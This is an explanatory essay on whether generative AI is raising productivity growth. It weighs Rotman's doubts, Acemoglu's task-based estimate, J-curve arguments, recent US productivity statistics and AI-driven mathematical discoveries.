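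The payroll data fit this account. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Young workers' employment fell where AI did the task but did not show the same decline where it helped. For workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where AI was used more to help. The economists suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which is much of what new graduates offer, and makes knowledge that comes only with practice more valuable.

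## Why did Rotman warn against reading these gains as economy-wide growth?

In *How to fine-tune AI for prosperity* (August 2024), Rotman doubted that generative AI's gains on particular tasks would be enough to end the slowdown in productivity growth. He argued that such gains come only once and that few companies were using the technology. It was also poorly suited to some of the largest industries, and companies would have to reorganise before they benefited. Since then, US productivity has grown faster than it did in the decade after 2005, but most economists who have looked for AI's contribution have found it small.

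### One-time jumps and lasting growth

When a company gives its support agents an AI assistant, their output per hour rises as the tool spreads, then levels off at the higher rate once everyone has it. Rotman contrasted this one-time gain with better invention, which could raise growth permanently because new products and methods would keep arriving.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated, after which output per hour stayed higher but grew no faster than before. They contrast the light bulb with two kinds of technology that raise growth for longer. General-purpose technologies, such as the dynamo, keep improving and lead to further inventions. "Inventions in the method of invention", such as the microscope, make research itself more productive.

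The difference between a one-time gain and faster growth can take decades to show. Suppose output per hour grows 1.5% a year in two countries. One then gets a single 15% gain, while the other raises its yearly growth to 2%. The first country stays ahead for about 28 years. After 60 years, the second country's output per hour is 34% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate, while the first's is still 15% higher.

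Rotman's argument works best for a tool that stays the same. The support agents' assistant ran on GPT-3, and a company that replaced it with a much better model could get a second jump in productivity, then a third. A long run of jumps would look like growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank, think AI has the characteristics of a general-purpose technology, including continued improvement. That makes lasting growth possible but gives little indication of when it would start.

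### Few users, and industries it didn't suit

Rotman's second reason was that few businesses were using AI yet. He cited US Census Bureau figures showing that 3.7% of American businesses were using it in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. A survey that counts businesses equally gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank, so the share of workers whose employers used AI may have been a good deal higher, but most of the economy had still not started using it.

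Adoption has since grown rapidly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, described a similar pattern in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai, which Feng (2026) wrote up in July in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"). Furman guessed that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were getting large gains, while most had not yet applied it on any scale.

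Firms that have adopted AI may still use it for only a small part of their work. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, a reprint from The Economist, describes most use as help with separate tasks, such as writing or looking something up, rather than automation of whole jobs. Rotman's warning has therefore held up well, although the low figures he quoted are long out of date.

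He also worried that large sectors such as manufacturing lacked suitable models and data for using the technology. Language models learn mainly from text, and there is plenty of text about contracts and computer code. But the information a manufacturer needs may be in machine settings and sensor readings that it has never organised and would not want to share.

The latest figures fit this. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports growth of only 0.3% in manufacturing. Both rates are annualised, meaning they show the growth there would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year. However, one quarter is limited evidence, and manufacturing productivity can be weak for reasons unrelated to AI.

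### The forecasts, and Acemoglu's sum

Economists had given Rotman very different forecasts. Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, expected a boost of 1% to 1.5% by 2025. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected total factor productivity to rise by about 0.6% over ten years, or roughly 0.06% a year.

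Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, gets his figure from a result known as Hulten's theorem. If an activity accounts for 5% of the economy's costs and becomes 14% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with about 0.7% fewer resources (0.05 × 0.14). *AI Economics* (2026), an online explainer, writes the sum out with four factors:

TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can do × share of those worth doing with AI × labour's share of costs × saving per task

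Acemoglu's values for these are roughly 20%, 23%, 53.5% and 27%. The first two multiply to 4.6%, the share of all work that he expects AI to affect within ten years. In this calculation, AI cuts labour costs by 27%, and labour makes up 53.5% of total costs, so an affected task becomes 14.4% cheaper. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Acemoglu's first draft, in April 2024, gave a slightly higher figure, 0.71%. But the experiments behind it covered work that was fairly easy for AI to learn, while many other tasks depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for these tasks, he lowered the draft's estimate to less than 0.55%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Rotman's "about 0.6%" is a fair rounding.

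The 27% is the simple average of two results from Rotman's articles, 40% for the writing experiment and 14% for the support agents. The writers needed 40% less time, whereas the agents resolved 14% more issues per hour, which means about 12% less time per issue. Averaging 40% and 12% gives 26%, so the mistake of mixing the two measures hardly matters. The choice of studies matters more, since the TFP gain would be 1.0% with the writing result alone and 0.3% with the support result alone.

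All of these are small numbers, because 4.6% is a small share of the economy. Here is how the answer changes with that share if the saving on each task stays at 14.4%:

| Share of all work affected | TFP gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 20% (every task he thinks AI can do) | 2.9% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 0.70% |

A gain of 0.71 percentage points, apparently per year, is described as plausible on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and by this calculation AI would have to affect half of all work to produce it. Goldman forecasts labour productivity, which also rises when firms buy more equipment. Even if that effect doubled the figures in the table, AI would have to change a little more than half of all work, or save much more on each task, to reach Goldman's 1.5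 points a year.

The main dispute is therefore over the share of work, and Acemoglu's figure of 23% is open to challenge. It comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated how much of the work that computer vision could do was worth automating at current prices. Language models have different costs. They have also improved greatly since early 2024, so AI must now be able to do more tasks than he counted. The saving per task is less disputed. In a review cited by The Nightly, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found average productivity gains of 15% to 30% in real workplaces, equivalent to savings of 13% to 23%, which is somewhat less than the 27% Acemoglu assumed.

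*contra acemoglu on ai*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but excludes the most important ways it could have one. For instance, if more fields of research could make advances by using large amounts of computing, productivity growth might double. This objection is serious because Hulten's theorem adds up savings on work that people already do, so it misses the gains from new drugs or materials. But the objection depends on AI speeding up research of a kind that reaches the economy, and in 2024 there was little evidence of that.

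The period Korinek's forecast covered has passed, and the national figures show no clear sign of a boost that large by 2025. In July 2026, Furman guessed that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If nearly all of that came after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, it is about 0.14 points a year. That is twice Acemoglu's yearly rate (though Furman was referring to labour productivity) and about a tenth of Goldman's. Goldman's forecast was for the ten years after adoption becomes widespread, so it is too early to call it wrong.

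### Reorganisation and the J curve

For his last reason, Rotman drew on James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and on the history of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The usual explanation of the "Solow paradox" is that companies had bought computers but hadn't changed how they worked. Similarly, a hospital might use AI to write a discharge letter in one minute instead of 20. But if the patient still waits all afternoon for the pharmacist, the hospital won't free the bed any sooner until it changes how the whole ward works.

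Brynjolfsson and others describe the delay as a J curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people assigns five of them to redesigning its work around AI. The other 95 produce what they did before, so output per worker falls by 5%. The new way of working is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. Later, the redesign raises measured productivity above where it started.

Some firms seem to be at the bottom of the J-curve. Furman told Yicai that one group of firms had hired many people to explore AI but had not yet mastered it, so their hours had risen but their output had not. He expects these firms to benefit eventually, and those that have not started using AI to do so later, even if the models never improve again.

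In his December 2025 exchange with Richard Waters, Rotman was not convinced that a J curve would bring the payoff. Productivity growth had been weak since the mid-2000s, even as companies adopted one digital technology after another. If each had followed a J curve, some of the upswings should already have come.

This is a fair challenge, because the J curve can be made to fit almost any result. Its supporters can read weak growth as the investment phase and strong growth as the gains that follow. Computers did eventually speed up productivity growth, but only briefly. In Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey points out that the US has had only one burst of fast productivity growth since the 1970s, around 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. However, a poor record for smartphones and social media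 is only weak evidence about AI, which can do a much wider range of paid work.

Rotman also argued in the exchange for AI that extends what workers can do. The case for this is economic as well as social. If an employer replaces an agent who costs $20 an hour with a system that costs $18, the agent loses a job and the economy gains only $2 an hour. A tool that lets the agent solve problems nobody at the firm could solve before might be worth far more. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, gave Yicai the example of radiologists. He said hospitals want more of them because doctors with AI can read far more scans, although some people had expected AI to make radiologists useless.

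### US productivity from 2024 to 2026

By early 2026, supporters of the J curve thought they could see the upswing. In February, before the official figures for 2025 were out, Brynjolfsson argued that the take-off had become visible and put US productivity growth for that year at 2.7%.

The official figures for productivity growth in 2025 were lower than Brynjolfsson's. The first estimate, released in March, was 2.2%, down from 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US* summary of the release. A later revision, reprinted in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, cut it to 2.1%. Brynjolfsson's number is closer to the growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported in March as 2.8%. The revision reduced that to 2.5%.

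| Period | Growth in US labour productivity |
|---|---|
| 2024, yearly average | 3.0% |
| 2025, yearly average | 2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) for August and its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The figures cover nonfarm businesses, and the bureau may still revise the recent ones. Quarterly growth varies so much that single quarters are easy to misuse. Productivity grew at an annualised rate of 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025, 1.8% in the fourth, 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026 and 3.6% in the third.

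Productivity growth of about 2% is well above the 1.3% a year of 2005 to 2015, but below the 2.8% of the decade before. Growth has improved since Rotman first wrote about the slowdown, but the timing does not suggest that AI is the main cause. Productivity grew fastest in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI and the models were much weaker. Furman calculates that growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, and that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far.

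Output per hour can also rise without any better technology. Firms often keep underused staff when orders are scarce, and the same people produce more when orders return. Frey therefore prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. He expects AI's gains to disappoint because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. One likely bottleneck is checking, since somebody has to read a contract that an AI has drafted but doesn't have to redo a spreadsheet's sums.

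Mihov concluded more bluntly that there had been no AI miracle. He calculated that none of the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025 came from total factor productivity (TFP), and that TFP fell in 2026. However, estimates of TFP for a single year are unreliable because they include any measurement errors.

Spending on data centres complicates the picture because it raises GDP whether or not anybody uses AI well. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimated its effect in November with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3%, because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment went on imports. Including the accompanying stock market boom, the gain was 0.6%. Some of that came from lower unemployment rather than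 higher output per worker.

Furman left productivity gains from using AI out of that calculation. He believes they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". His caution is somewhat more credible because he isn't a pessimist. He told Yicai he expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, which would be the extra percentage point Rotman has hoped for since 2016. He does not expect the 10% a year that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

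### Gains through science

If AI is to raise growth permanently, much of the effect would probably come through invention, and Rotman expected gains through science to take decades. AI has moved much faster in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI in November 2026, reports that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, had been open since 1859.

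Results like this are strong evidence that AI can now make discoveries, not just help people write them up. They weaken Acemoglu's case for leaving research out of his calculation. But a theorem adds almost nothing to GDP until somebody uses it, and even a great result may have little practical effect. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI in October, that multiply whole numbers in fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. The saving is very slight, so it is unlikely to reduce anyone's computing bill much.

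Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check every step of a proof within hours or days. A chemist has to make the new material and test it, and a drug company has to wait to see what happens to patients. Suppose a medicine takes three years to discover and nine more to test, approve and manufacture. If AI cut the discovery to a month, patients would still wait about nine years. Rotman may therefore have been too cautious about how soon AI would make discoveries but right about how long they take to affect growth. The productivity figures cannot yet settle this, because the latest ones end in September 2026, before either result appeared.
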